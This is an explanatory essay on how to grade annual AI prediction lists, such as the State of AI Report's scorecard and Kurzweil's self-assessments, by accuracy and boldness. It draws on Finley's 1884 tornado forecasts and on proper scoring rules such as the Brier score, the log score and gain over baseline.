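# Grading Annual AI Predictions by Accuracy and Boldness

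## Why a hit rate cannot rank AI forecasters

Investors, researchers and commentators publish short annual lists of predictions about what will happen in artificial intelligence over the next twelve months, mostly in the autumn or around the new year. The predictions cover new models, company deals, laws, computer chips and accidents. Some forecasters grade their own predictions a year later. The investment firm Radical Ventures (2025), for example, published ten predictions at the end of 2024 and began its review a year later with its incorrect prediction that Meta would start charging for its Llama models. The usual summary of such a review is a hit rate, the share of graded predictions that came true.

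One of the best documented lists of predictions is in the State of AI Report, a yearly survey of AI research, industry and politics by the AI investor Nathan Benaich. Benaich (2026) presented the ninth edition, *The State of AI Report 2026*, on October 8, 2026. Each edition since 2018 has ended with about ten predictions for the coming year. Benaich and his co-authors aim to give each prediction a named event, a threshold and a deadline, so that anybody can check it. A year later they grade it as a hit, a partial or a miss, with a one-line justification. They say they never edit the original wording or quietly revise a verdict. A partial is a prediction that was right in direction but failed on a specific condition, for example because it named the right trend but the wrong company. Because they grade their own predictions, they advise readers to treat the partials "with appropriate suspicion".

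Of the 69 predictions graded through the October 2026 edition, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48% (33/69) if only full hits count, and 57% (39.5/69) if each partial counts as half a hit. With half credit, the yearly rate has ranged from 44% for the 2018 list to 75% for the 2019 list. Nine more predictions remain open until 2027.

Benaich and his co-authors write that "the honest benchmark is not a coin flip" for their 48% hit rate, which is slightly below what a coin would be expected to score. Most of their predictions, they argue, concern things that seldom happen in any given year, such as the collapse of one particular acquisition, so a person who predicted that nothing unusual would happen could score well without telling anybody anything. The argument is sound, but it fits some of their predictions much better than others, and it does not supply another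 number to compare the 48% with.

### Near-certainties and long shots on one list

The scorecard in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* lists the wording and verdict of every prediction since 2018, and the predictions range from safe to bold. One from the 2019 edition was that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles that year. It was a hit, as the highest figure cited in the grading was Waymo's 1.45 million, about a tenth of the threshold. The 2018 prediction that a laboratory in China would make a significant research breakthrough was also a hit. A bolder prediction, from the 2025 edition, was that a video game generated by AI in real time would become the year's most-watched title on the streaming site Twitch, which was a miss. Another from that edition was that President Trump would ban state AI laws by executive order and the Supreme Court would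 find the order unconstitutional. This required an order, a lawsuit and a Supreme Court ruling within about twelve months. Trump did issue an order against state AI laws, but no such ruling followed, and the verdict was a partial.

Two hits from the 2024 edition also show that a hit rate ignores how hard a prediction was. One was that competitors would not significantly weaken the chipmaker NVIDIA's market position, and the other was that an open-source model would surpass o1, OpenAI's new reasoning model, on a range of standard tests. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so within three months. In the State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*, Benaich and his co-authors pick the o1 prediction as their best "by degree of difficulty", yet it adds no more to the hit rate than the NVIDIA prediction. They attached no probability to either prediction.

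An invented example shows how much a hit rate can distort a ranking. Suppose one forecaster predicts ten events that well-informed outsiders each give a 90% chance, and seven happen. A second forecaster predicts ten events that the outsiders each give a 10% chance, and four happen. The first forecaster has the higher hit rate, 70% to 40%. But the outsiders' probabilities imply nine hits for the first forecaster and one for the second, so the first got two fewer than expected and the second got three more. Luck is a poor explanation of the second result, because if the outsiders were right and the events were independent, only about one in eighty such lists would have four or more hits.

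A gap between two published hit rates is weak evidence that one forecaster is better than the other. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, counted sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. Whether that is a better performance than a 48% hit rate depends on how likely each set of predicted events looked beforehand.

### Finley's tornadoes

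Meteorologists ran into this problem in the 1880s. From March to May 1884, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favored tornadoes, usually twice a day. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results into a two-by-two table.

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
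| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley counted a forecast as correct if he predicted a tornado and one came, or if he predicted none and none came. By that count, 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 of his 2,803 forecasts were correct, or 96.6%. G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal two months later. Someone who forecast "no tornado" all 2,803 times would have been right the 2,752 times no tornado came, or 98.2%.

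The lazy rule gets 44 more forecasts right than Finley did. The two differ only when Finley forecast a tornado, and the table shows that he was right 28 of those times and wrong 72 times. Under this way of counting, warning of tornadoes improves on the lazy rule's score only if more than half of the warnings come true. In Murphy's monthly figures, Finley managed that in only one group, the eight-hour forecasts for May, where 8 of his 10 warnings were right.

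Yet Finley's forecasts were clearly informative. Tornadoes occurred on 1.8% of all occasions, but on 28% of those for which he had forecast one and fewer than 1% of those for which he had not. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, an Australian teaching page on the case, notes that he predicted slightly more than half of all the tornadoes. The percentage of correct forecasts therefore ranks a rule with no information above a forecaster who had a good deal of it.

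Gilbert found a "serious fallacy" in Finley's assumption that forecasting a tornado and forecasting no tornado were equally difficult. He proposed subtracting the successes expected by chance. If Finley had scattered his 100 warnings at random, about 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 of them would have coincided with a tornado. On 123 occasions, Finley forecast a tornado, one occurred, or both. Gilbert subtracted 1.8 from both Finley's 28 successes and the 123 occasions, then divided 26.2 by 121.2 to get 0.216, where a perfect score is 1. A few months later, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed another measure, the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast (0.549) minus the share of tornado-free occasions on which he had raised a false alarm (0.026), which comes to 0.523. Always answering "no tornado" scores zero on both measures. Finley therefore beat that rule by either measure, but Peirce's score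 for him was more than twice Gilbert's. The meteorologist Wladimir Köppen, who reexamined the data in 1893, doubted that any single number could express the worth of a prediction.

JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from a working group of the World Meteorological Organization, defines "hit rate" as the share of tornadoes that were correctly forecast, which was 28 out of 51 in Finley's case. The hit rate of an AI prediction list is closer to his other fraction, 28 out of 100, the share of predicted events that happened. Finley had to forecast for every district on every occasion, so a critic could count the quiet days, but a list-maker chooses ten statements from an unlimited supply and leaves no record of the questions passed over. A list-maker can therefore get a high hit rate by choosing safe predictions, similar to forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, the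 guide's example of a forecast with high quality and little value.

### The basic terms

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, such as 70%, while a plain prediction gives only a yes or a no. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), a study of how well AI language models forecast real events, shows why this matters with an example. In it, an event has a true chance of 60%, and Alice says 60% while Bob says 100%. If they have to answer yes or no, both answer yes, and over many such events both are right 60% of the time. Their hit rates are identical even though only Alice knows the odds, so a score has to use the stated probabilities to tell them apart.

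Resolution is the decision, by stated criteria, whether a predicted event happened by its deadline. In the prediction markets from which Yang and colleagues drew their questions, people trade contracts on future events, and every contract resolves to yes or no. There is no partial. (Meteorologists also use the word "resolution" for a forecaster's ability to sort occasions into groups with different outcomes, which is a separate matter.)

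A base rate is how often events of a given kind happen in a given period. For Finley's tornadoes, it was 51 in 2,803, or 1.8% per district and forecast period. The baseline is the probability that a well-informed outsider would have given the event at the time of the prediction. The base rate is one way to estimate the baseline, but the two can differ. When the weather map showed a violent storm system over Kansas, for example, an informed outsider would have put the chance of a tornado there well above 1.8%.

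Market prices offer another estimate. If a contract that pays one dollar on "yes" costs 80 cents, Yang and colleagues treat the baseline as 80%. Protos' *This bot only bets 'No' on Polymarket* describes a trading program that the artist Sterling Crispin wrote because 73.3% of all questions on Polymarket, a large prediction market, have resolved to "no". Like the tornado rule, the program always predicts the more common outcome, and across the whole market it would be right almost three times out of four. But if a "no" contract costs 75 cents and pays a dollar 73.3% of the time, the buyer loses nearly two cents per purchase on average. Other traders also know the base rate, so the price reflects it. Crispin acknowledged that the program had to buy below 73 cents to profit in the long term.

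Boldness is the distance between a forecaster's probability and the baseline. Kadous, Mercer and Thayer used the word similarly in their study of stock analysts, for the distance between an analyst's forecast and the consensus. Guthrie and Franck (2023), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, instead use it for how widely a forecaster's probabilities are spread. By their definition, a forecaster can be bold while agreeing with everyone else, if the shared probabilities range from very low to very high.

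Difficulty is how badly forecasters in general score on a question. It is easy to confuse with boldness, but a forecast on a difficult question need not be bold. A fair coin flip is difficult to call because half of all calls fail, however long anybody studies the coin. Yet a forecast of 50% is not bold, because it matches the baseline, and any bolder forecast would give the wrong probability. A question is also not necessarily difficult because the event is rare. Most people who say 2% for a tornado tomorrow will score very well, but it is hard to identify the few days when 2% is much too low.

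Confidence is different from boldness, which measures how far a forecast is from everyone else's. A forecaster who says 60% for an event that everyone else puts at 5% is very bold, by 55 percentage points, but not highly confident. The forecast still leaves a 40% chance that the event will not happen, so a miss would not be very embarrassing. A forecaster who says 99% when everyone else says 98% is highly confident but bold by only one point.

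Forecasts are well calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration describes a set of forecasts, since a single event either happens or does not. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be useless. Guthrie and Franck give the example of the 2020–21 National Hockey League season, in which the home team won 53% of games. A forecaster who said 53% before every game would have been well calibrated, but would not have identified which games the home team was more likely to win.

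The State of AI Report gives no probabilities for its predictions, so nobody can work out how well calibrated they are. With 48% full hits, Benaich and his co-authors were close to perfectly calibrated if they privately gave each prediction about a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each one 80%.

### The order of a fair grade

A fair grade starts with settling what would make the prediction true. For the 2024 prediction that an open-source model would beat o1, that means deciding which tests count, how many of them the model has to win, and by what date. Benaich and his co-authors called the prediction a hit, citing DeepSeek-R1's results on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of software repairs.

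The grader then sets the baseline, which is the probability a well-informed outsider would have given the prediction in October 2024. Only evidence from before the outcome may count. Someone who already knows about DeepSeek-R1 will find it hard to ignore, so a probability recorded at the time is worth more than one reconstructed later.

The score then compares both the forecaster's probability and the baseline with what happened. A forecaster who repeated the baseline should gain nothing, whether or not the event occurred. One who said 60% when outsiders said 10% should gain a lot if it occurred and lose something if it did not.

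Comparing forecasters comes last, and it requires many questions and some allowance for people having answered different ones. Timing also matters. Yang and colleagues note that the same event may be highly uncertain a week ahead and almost settled a few hours before the deadline, so raw scores from different times mix the forecaster's skill with the question's difficulty.

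## Deciding whether a prediction came true

A prediction is easiest to resolve if its author specifies five things in advance: the event, the threshold, the deadline, the source of evidence, and a judge other than the author. The State of AI Report's 2021 list included a prediction that specified the first four. It said that JAX, a machine learning framework, would grow from 1% to 5% of the code repositories created each month, according to the website Papers With Code. A year later, *State of AI Report* (Hogarth and Benaich, 2022) found that the share was still below 1% and recorded a miss. Hogarth and Benaich were grading their own prediction, but this hardly mattered because anyone could check the same chart.

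Looser wording leaves more for the judge to decide. The same list predicted that the AI laboratory DeepMind would release "a major research breakthrough in the physical sciences". Hogarth and Benaich judged that this had come true, citing work on knots, a 40-year-old conjecture in algebra and the energies of electrons. Only the last is clearly physical science, and they had not said beforehand what would make a breakthrough "major".

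A prediction can also have a clear threshold but no reliable source to check it against. A 2022 prediction said that a leading language model would train on ten times as much data as Chinchilla, an earlier DeepMind model. The State of AI Report's scorecard lists it as a hit because GPT-4 "reportedly" trained on about 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text), against Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion. The GPT-4 figure is unconfirmed, and it is 9.3 times Chinchilla's, just under the threshold.

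Some forecasters have looked for an outside judge. In *AI predictions 2025 report card*, Taylor-Watt graded his 2024 predictions himself, then asked three AI assistants to grade those for 2025. ChatGPT gave 8 out of 10 to his prediction that Google would consolidate its lead in AI video generation, although it noted that rivals had narrowed the gap. A mark out of ten measures how good a prediction looks in retrospect rather than whether the event happened, and an outside judge is of limited use without criteria for deciding that.

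In *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025), a commentator on the forum LessWrong opened a market on Manifold, a prediction market site, for each of the State of AI Report's ten new predictions. The commentator's rule was that each market would settle according to the verdict of Benaich and his co-authors, so traders had to forecast both what would happen and how the authors would grade themselves.

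### Joined conditions and half credit

Many predictions on the annual lists join two conditions. In 2019, for example, the State of AI Report predicted that Google would have a major breakthrough in quantum computing hardware, and that this would trigger the formation of at least five startups in quantum machine learning. The chance that two conditions both hold is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given that A happens).

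Suppose a prediction requires both A and B, and each has a 30% chance. If they are unrelated, the chance of both is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If they tend to occur together, so that B happens 70% of the time when A does, the chance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%. It can never be more than 30%, because two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone. If the prediction requires only A or B, and they are unrelated, the chance rises to 51%.

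In the quantum case, Google had its breakthrough but only about four startups appeared, and the verdict was a partial. Giving half credit for a partial removes the penalty for joining conditions. In the example above of two unrelated conditions, each with a 30% chance, both hold 9% of the time and exactly one holds 42% of the time. The expected credit is therefore 0.09 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.30, the same as for predicting a single 30% event. This is also true if the conditions are related, because with half a hit for each condition, the expected credit is always the average of the two chances. A forecaster who earns half credit can therefore make a claim sound much more daring by adding a second, equally likely condition, without lowering the expected score.

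Giving half credit to predictions graded as partial raises the State of AI Report's overall rate by about nine percentage points, and its rate for the 2025 list from 20% to 45%. Some of these predictions combined claims, only some of which came true. Others were near misses, since the report's definition of partial also covers a threshold that was "approached but not crossed". It would be cleaner to split a combined claim into separate predictions before the outcome is known and grade each one as true or false.

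### Checking the verdicts against the wording

Four of the hits from before 2025 look doubtful when compared with the wording of the prediction.

The first concerns ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The 2021 prediction was that small models combining two types of neural network would match the best accuracy at the time with ten times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The record holder, CoAtNet-7, labeled 90.88% of images correctly with 2.44 billion parameters, so a hit required at least that accuracy with about 244 million. Hogarth and Benaich cited Google's MaxViT, which reached 89.53% with 475 million parameters, about five times fewer than CoAtNet-7. They themselves wrote that it "almost matched" the record. Because MaxViT missed both thresholds, the prediction deserved a partial at most.

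The 2020 list included a prediction that "we see the first 10 trillion parameter model". *State of AI Report* (Hogarth and Benaich, 2021) cited a demonstration by Microsoft that it could train models with up to 32 trillion parameters, but added that it was unclear whether such models could learn better representations than existing ones. The current scorecard leaves out this caveat. Hogarth and Benaich cited no finished model that somebody could use, so the verdict depends on whether a demonstration of training capacity counts as a model.

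The clearest error concerns the prediction, printed in TIME (2023) when it came out, that an AI-generated song would enter the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or the Spotify Top Hits 2024. The scorecard counts it as correct for two reasons. The first is that "Heart on My Sleeve" had "already" done this, but an event from before a prediction cannot fulfil it. The second is that another AI song reached number 27 in Germany, which is the wrong chart and well outside the top ten.

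The fourth doubtful hit is a 2023 prediction about computer chips. In the scorecard, the prediction is that a large AI company "acquires or builds" a company making chips for inference, the running of finished AI models. According to a note beside the verdict, the 2024 edition had "broadened" the prediction to this wording. Learn Prompting's *Key Takeaways from State of AI Report 2024 and 2025 Predictions* also gives the broader version, "building/acquiring", in its summary of that edition. Benaich and his co-authors say they never edit a prediction's original wording, but here they graded a version that was easier to fulfil. As evidence, they cited reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was raising huge sums, and the fact that large cloud companies were designing their own chips. They mentioned no acquisition, so the prediction fails if the original condition was "acquires",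 and it is doubtful even with "or builds" added.

Downgrading these four hits reduces the total from 33 to 29 and the strict hit rate from 48% to 42%. The same objection applies to two more hits, the prediction about Chinchilla and a 2021 prediction that AI agents using a type of network called a transformer, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), would surpass human performance in large and rich games. For the 2021 prediction, Hogarth and Benaich cited DeepMind's Gato, for "progress in this direction", and a second system that solved tasks in Atari games. They noted that Gato was not trained with reinforcement learning. Downgrading these two hits as well reduces the rate to 39%.

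Some of the doubtful verdicts go against the authors. They graded their 2018 prediction that deep learning would continue to dominate without major alternatives as only partial, although their explanation begins with "Yes". The LessWrong commentator called their grading of the 2024 list "tough but fair" and quoted the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thought they could have claimed seven or eight hits instead of five.

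That commentary also records a "no" for two 2024 predictions that the scorecard now lists as partials. One was about a sovereign investment in an American AI laboratory, and the other was about a softer start for the EU's AI Act. Either the commentator simplified the verdicts or somebody has since changed them. The strict rate is the same either way, but counting both as misses would lower the rate with half credit by between one and two points.

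### Grading too early and coming true too late

A fixed grading date causes trouble when a prediction's deadline falls after it. Predictions that are still unresolved on that date should stay open. In 2025 the State of AI Report predicted that opposition to data centers would sway certain midterm or gubernatorial elections in November 2026. Benaich published the next edition, with its verdicts, on October 8, about four weeks before the vote. It graded the prediction as partial because opposition had become a campaign issue and critics of data centers had won primaries, while the effect on the general election was "unresolved at publication". Two years earlier, the report had also given a partial before election day to a prediction that a generative AI company would face an investigation over misuse in the 2024 US election, with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time."

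Early grading can give the right answer. In October 2021, Hogarth and Benaich recorded a hit for their prediction that NVIDIA would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm. The deal was then late and under investigation but still pending, and the companies abandoned it in February 2022. Neither of the two election predictions was a hit, so removing them from the count would raise the strict rate, but only from 48% to 49%.

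The opposite problem is a prediction that comes true after its deadline. In their 2022 edition, Hogarth and Benaich regraded five earlier misses on a slide headed "better late than never", marking four as "Yes" and one as "Sort of". One of the four was the 2018 prediction that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. Another was that a government would block an American or Chinese takeover of a leading machine learning company. As evidence they cited the failed Arm deal, which they had already used to count a different prediction as a hit.

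The official scorecard still counts all five as misses, which Benaich and his co-authors defend on the grounds that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast." They are right, because extra time makes almost any prediction safer. An event with a 20% chance each year, independently of other years, has a 67% chance of happening within five years. A forecaster who gave it one year made a much bolder claim than one who gave it five, and should not get both credit for boldness and extra time. But a prediction that comes true a year late still shows more understanding than one that never does, so it is useful to record the date it came true next to the miss.

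Depending on the rule, the State of AI Report's strict hit rate ranges from 39% to 54%.

| Rule | Full hits out of 69 | Strict hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Published verdicts | 33 | 48% |
| Four doubtful hits downgraded | 29 | 42% |
| Six doubtful hits downgraded | 27 | 39% |
| Published verdicts plus four late arrivals | 37 | 54% |

One of the nine predictions in the 2026 edition reads, in full, "AGI 2027", and no rule can yet resolve it. In their 2022 glossary, Hogarth and Benaich used AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean future machines that could match and then exceed human cognitive ability "across all economically valuable tasks". Even if that definition still applies, it comes with no test, and the deadline could be either the October 2027 edition or the end of that year. People who disagree about what AGI means could reach opposite verdicts on the same AI system in 2027.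 Benaich and his co-authors could still fix this by publishing a test and naming a judge now. If they wait to choose the test until they grade the prediction, they will already know which tests the best models pass.

### Whether the grading became stricter in 2026

Two of the ten predictions on the 2025 list were hits, compared with five on each of the three previous lists. Another five were partials, compared with eight among the previous 59 predictions. If the 13 partials were scattered at random over all 69 predictions, a given list of ten would contain five or more about one time in sixty. So either the predictions or the grading had probably changed.

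Joined claims partly explain why the 2025 list fell short of the usual five hits. Five of the 2025 predictions link two separate developments, such as a film that wins major praise and also sparks a backlash, and they produced four partials and a miss. These verdicts are consistent with the one in 2020 on quantum startups, when four startups out of the required five earned only a partial. They are stricter than the verdict on ImageNet, where Hogarth and Benaich recorded a hit although both conditions had failed. By that more generous standard, three of the 2025 partials (on data centers, the film and scientific discoveries by AI agents) might have counted as hits, which would have brought the total to five.

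But the grading in 2026 was not strict throughout. One of the two hits was the prediction that a major AI laboratory would release its frontier models openly to win over the US administration. The scorecard cites several releases and some lobbying for open models, but no evidence that any laboratory acted for that reason. The predictions may also have been harder. The expected number of hits was only 3.1 out of ten, according to an AI model that the LessWrong commentator consulted in October 2025. Either stricter treatment of joined claims or bolder predictions could explain the whole fall in hits, and the verdicts alone are not enough to separate the two.

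### Ray Kurzweil and his graders

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's record shows how much can depend on the judge. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He graded 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. Counting the first two groups as successes gave him a rate of 86%. In an earlier assessment, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he had counted 108 predictions in the same book and graded 102 (94%) as entirely or essentially correct.

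Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if it was likely to come true within the next couple of years. He defended the category using the example of his $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, meaning it could pass for a human in conversation. He accepted that he would lose the bet if a computer first passed in 2033, but argued that his vision of the future would still be essentially correct, since his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries. This is a reasonable defense of his general outlook, but it does not make the dated prediction true.

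He also read his own words generously. He marked his prediction that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" as correct, partly because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore small music players on their sleeves.

In *Assessing Kurzweil: the results*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) organized an independent grading of Kurzweil's predictions. He divided them into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers online, who made 531 judgments on a five-point scale from true to false. Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order, so nobody could choose which to grade. Armstrong's instructions, published in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, were to allow Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, and not to penalize trivial predictions, but also not to give him the benefit of the doubt over ambiguous wording. The test was whether a reader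 in 1999 could have understood the prediction and profited from it.

The volunteers judged 42% of the statements they graded true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not decide on the rest. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, judged 30% true and 57% false, but its results are less reliable because its members could choose which statements to grade. Dan Luu, who writes about software, later checked a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia and found 7% of them accurate.

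| Grader | Predictions | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier count | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 | 30% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% |

Besides self-grading, the results differ because the graders divided the text differently. One of Armstrong's volunteers cited two linked sentences in the book, one predicting that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and the other that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got one success out of two, although the successful half predicted hardly any change. Splitting can also count against a forecaster. If three statements depend on a fourth that turns out false, a grader who separates them records four failures instead of one.

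Giving each of the nine volunteers equal weight made very little difference to Armstrong's overall result, even though one of them had graded all 172 statements and supplied almost a third of the judgments. Volunteers can still disagree about individual statements when their averages are similar, and a later exercise measured this disagreement directly. For that exercise, Armstrong collected 3,078 judgments from 34 volunteers on 105 statements from Kurzweil's predictions about 2019. These volunteers were harsher than the first group, rating about a quarter of the statements true or weakly true and about two-thirds false or weakly false.

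On the five-point scale, the standard deviation of a statement's grades would be 0 if all the volunteers agreed, 1.4 if their grades were spread evenly, and 2 if half chose each extreme. The average was 0.97, so the volunteers agreed only moderately. They were unanimous on just five statements, all of which they called false. Unclear wording caused some of the difficulty. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, a reader quotes a sentence about employment and learning and asks, "What is Kurzweil talking about?" The most disputed statement had a standard deviation of 1.7, and Armstrong suspected that the volunteers interpreted "everywhere" and "rarely an issue" differently.

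## Scoring a prediction against what was already expected

Once a prediction has resolved, a grader can record the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A scoring rule is a formula that turns the forecaster's stated probability and this outcome into a score.

### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

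The log score, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If the logarithm is base 2, the score is in bits. A forecaster who says 80% scores log2(0.8) = −0.32 bits if the event happens and log2(0.2) = −2.32 bits if it does not. Higher is better, and the best possible score is zero. Each halving of the probability given to the actual outcome lowers the score by one bit.

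Both rules are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating their true probability, and only by stating it. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance is q but says p. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't control the second term, and the first is smallest when p = q. The expected log score is q × log(p) + (1 − q) × log(1 − p). It rises with p while p is below q and falls once p is above q, so it is also highest at p = q.

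Some scoring rules that look reasonable reward forecasters for misstating their probabilities. One such rule uses the probability given to what happened as the score, so a forecast of 80% earns 0.8 for a yes and 0.2 for a no. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a guide from a large forecasting platform, applies this rule to the question of whether a fair die will land on six. A forecaster who honestly says 17% averages 0.72, while one who says 5% averages 0.80, and one who says 0% would average even more. Under the log score, the honest forecaster has the highest average.

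*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows how badly an improper scoring rule can distort real forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery turned each of 16,015 sets of air pressure forecasts for the Pacific Northwest into a bell curve and looked for the width that gave the best average score. The original forecasts were overconfident, with typical errors about 1.55 times as large as their spread implied. Under four proper scores, the best curves were 1.6 to 2.4 times as wide as the original spread. Under the rule that scores a forecast by its probability density at the observed value, the best curves were one-twentieth as wide as the original spread.

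Counting correct yes-or-no answers, the method that could not distinguish Alice from Bob, is a borderline case because it gives a forecaster no reason to lie but also no reason to be precise.

Even a strictly proper scoring rule only encourages honest forecasts of the grader's verdict, which can differ from what happened. If graders reverse 5% of verdicts at random, an event with a 99% chance of happening has only about a 94% chance of being graded a yes, so a forecast of 94% gets the best expected score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that this kind of error can reward forecasters for avoiding extreme probabilities under the log score. It cites an error rate of 1–5% in an earlier study that used an AI search tool to resolve questions. The doubtful verdicts in the State of AI Report suggest that human graders may do no better.

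The two scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. If an event fails to happen, a forecaster who said 99% gets a Brier score of 0.980 and one who said 99.9% gets 0.998, only slightly worse, but their log scores are −6.6 and −10.0 bits. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity, which no later success can offset. Metaculus avoids this by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.

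This difference matters to people who have to act on forecasts. Each might take a precaution once the probability passes a personal threshold. Someone with an easy precaution and a lot to lose might act at 1%, and someone with a burdensome one only at 50%. Gneiting and Raftery, following earlier work by the statistician Mark Schervish, explain that a proper score can be read as a weighted average over such thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), so 1% counts about 25 times as much as 50%. The log score is therefore better for anybody who cares whether a forecaster can tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance, as readers of bold predictions usually should.

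### Why raw scores mislead

A forecaster who always predicts the base rate b of some kind of event has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for events with even odds but only 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. Someone who answers only questions about rare events can therefore get an excellent Brier score knowing only their base rate.

The same effect distorts comparisons when everybody answers the same questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set of 100 questions, of which 50 have even odds and 50 concern rare events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but can only say 50% on the other questions, for an average Brier score of (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125. A second forecaster gives every rare event a 5% chance but has some insight into the even-odds questions, which lowers the score on those from 0.25 to 0.15. The second forecaster's average is (0.0475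 + 0.15)/2, or about 0.10, which is the better score even though the first forecaster answered half of the questions perfectly.

Subtracting the score that the base rates would have earned does not solve this problem. Both forecasters then start from 0.149, but the first can improve on it by only 0.024, while the second improves on it by 0.05. On the squared scale, forecasters can gain little on rare events. On the log scale, the two forecasters' gains are almost equal. Perfect foresight about a 5% event adds 0.29 bits per question on average. The second forecaster gains 0.31 bits per question if their forecasts are well calibrated and always either 82% or 18%, which would give a Brier score of about 0.15.

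In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, the computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026) tested AI forecasting systems on questions from ForecastBench, a standard benchmark, and found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in performance. He reports results on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average Brier score. Always saying 50% scores 50 on this index, and perfect forecasts score 100. The index is easier to read than the Brier score, but forecasters can still score well by reciting base rates. Someone who always gives 5% for events that happen 5% of the time would score about 78.

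### Gain over baseline

The remedy is to compare the forecaster's log score with the score that the baseline would have earned on the same question. With p for the forecaster's probability and b for the baseline, the gain over baseline is

log2(p) − log2(b) = log2(p/b) if the event happens, and

log2(1 − p) − log2(1 − b) = log2((1 − p)/(1 − b)) if it does not.

A forecaster who repeats the baseline gains nothing, whatever the outcome. A forecaster gains one bit by giving the actual outcome twice the baseline's probability, and loses one bit by giving it half. If the grader sets b independently of the forecast, the forecaster cannot influence the subtracted term, so the gain is still a strictly proper score.

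The formula also describes the result of a bet. Suppose a gambler divides all their money between yes and no in the proportions p and 1 − p, at odds that would be fair if b were correct. If the event happens, the gambler's money grows by a factor of p/b, and if it does not, by a factor of (1 − p)/(1 − b). The gain in bits is the number of times the money doubles. Over a list of independent questions, a total of three bits means the forecaster assigned the actual set of outcomes eight times the probability that the baseline did. Statisticians call this ratio a Bayes factor, and Good called its logarithm the weight of evidence.

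If the forecaster's probability is correct, the average gain per question is

D(p, b) = p × log2(p/b) + (1 − p) × log2((1 − p)/(1 − b)).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when p = b and grows as p moves away from b in either direction. A forecaster who sincerely disagrees with the outsiders therefore always expects to gain by saying so, and to gain more when the disagreement is larger.

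The forecaster may be wrong. If the true chance is q, the average gain is D(q, b) − D(q, p), the baseline's distance from the truth minus the forecaster's. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) uses this divergence as one way to measure how far a forecast is from an event's actual probability. A forecaster gains on average only by being closer to the truth than the baseline. If the baseline is exactly right, every departure from it loses on average, and larger departures lose more. The formula gives no bonus for boldness itself, though a bolder forecast can gain or lose more.

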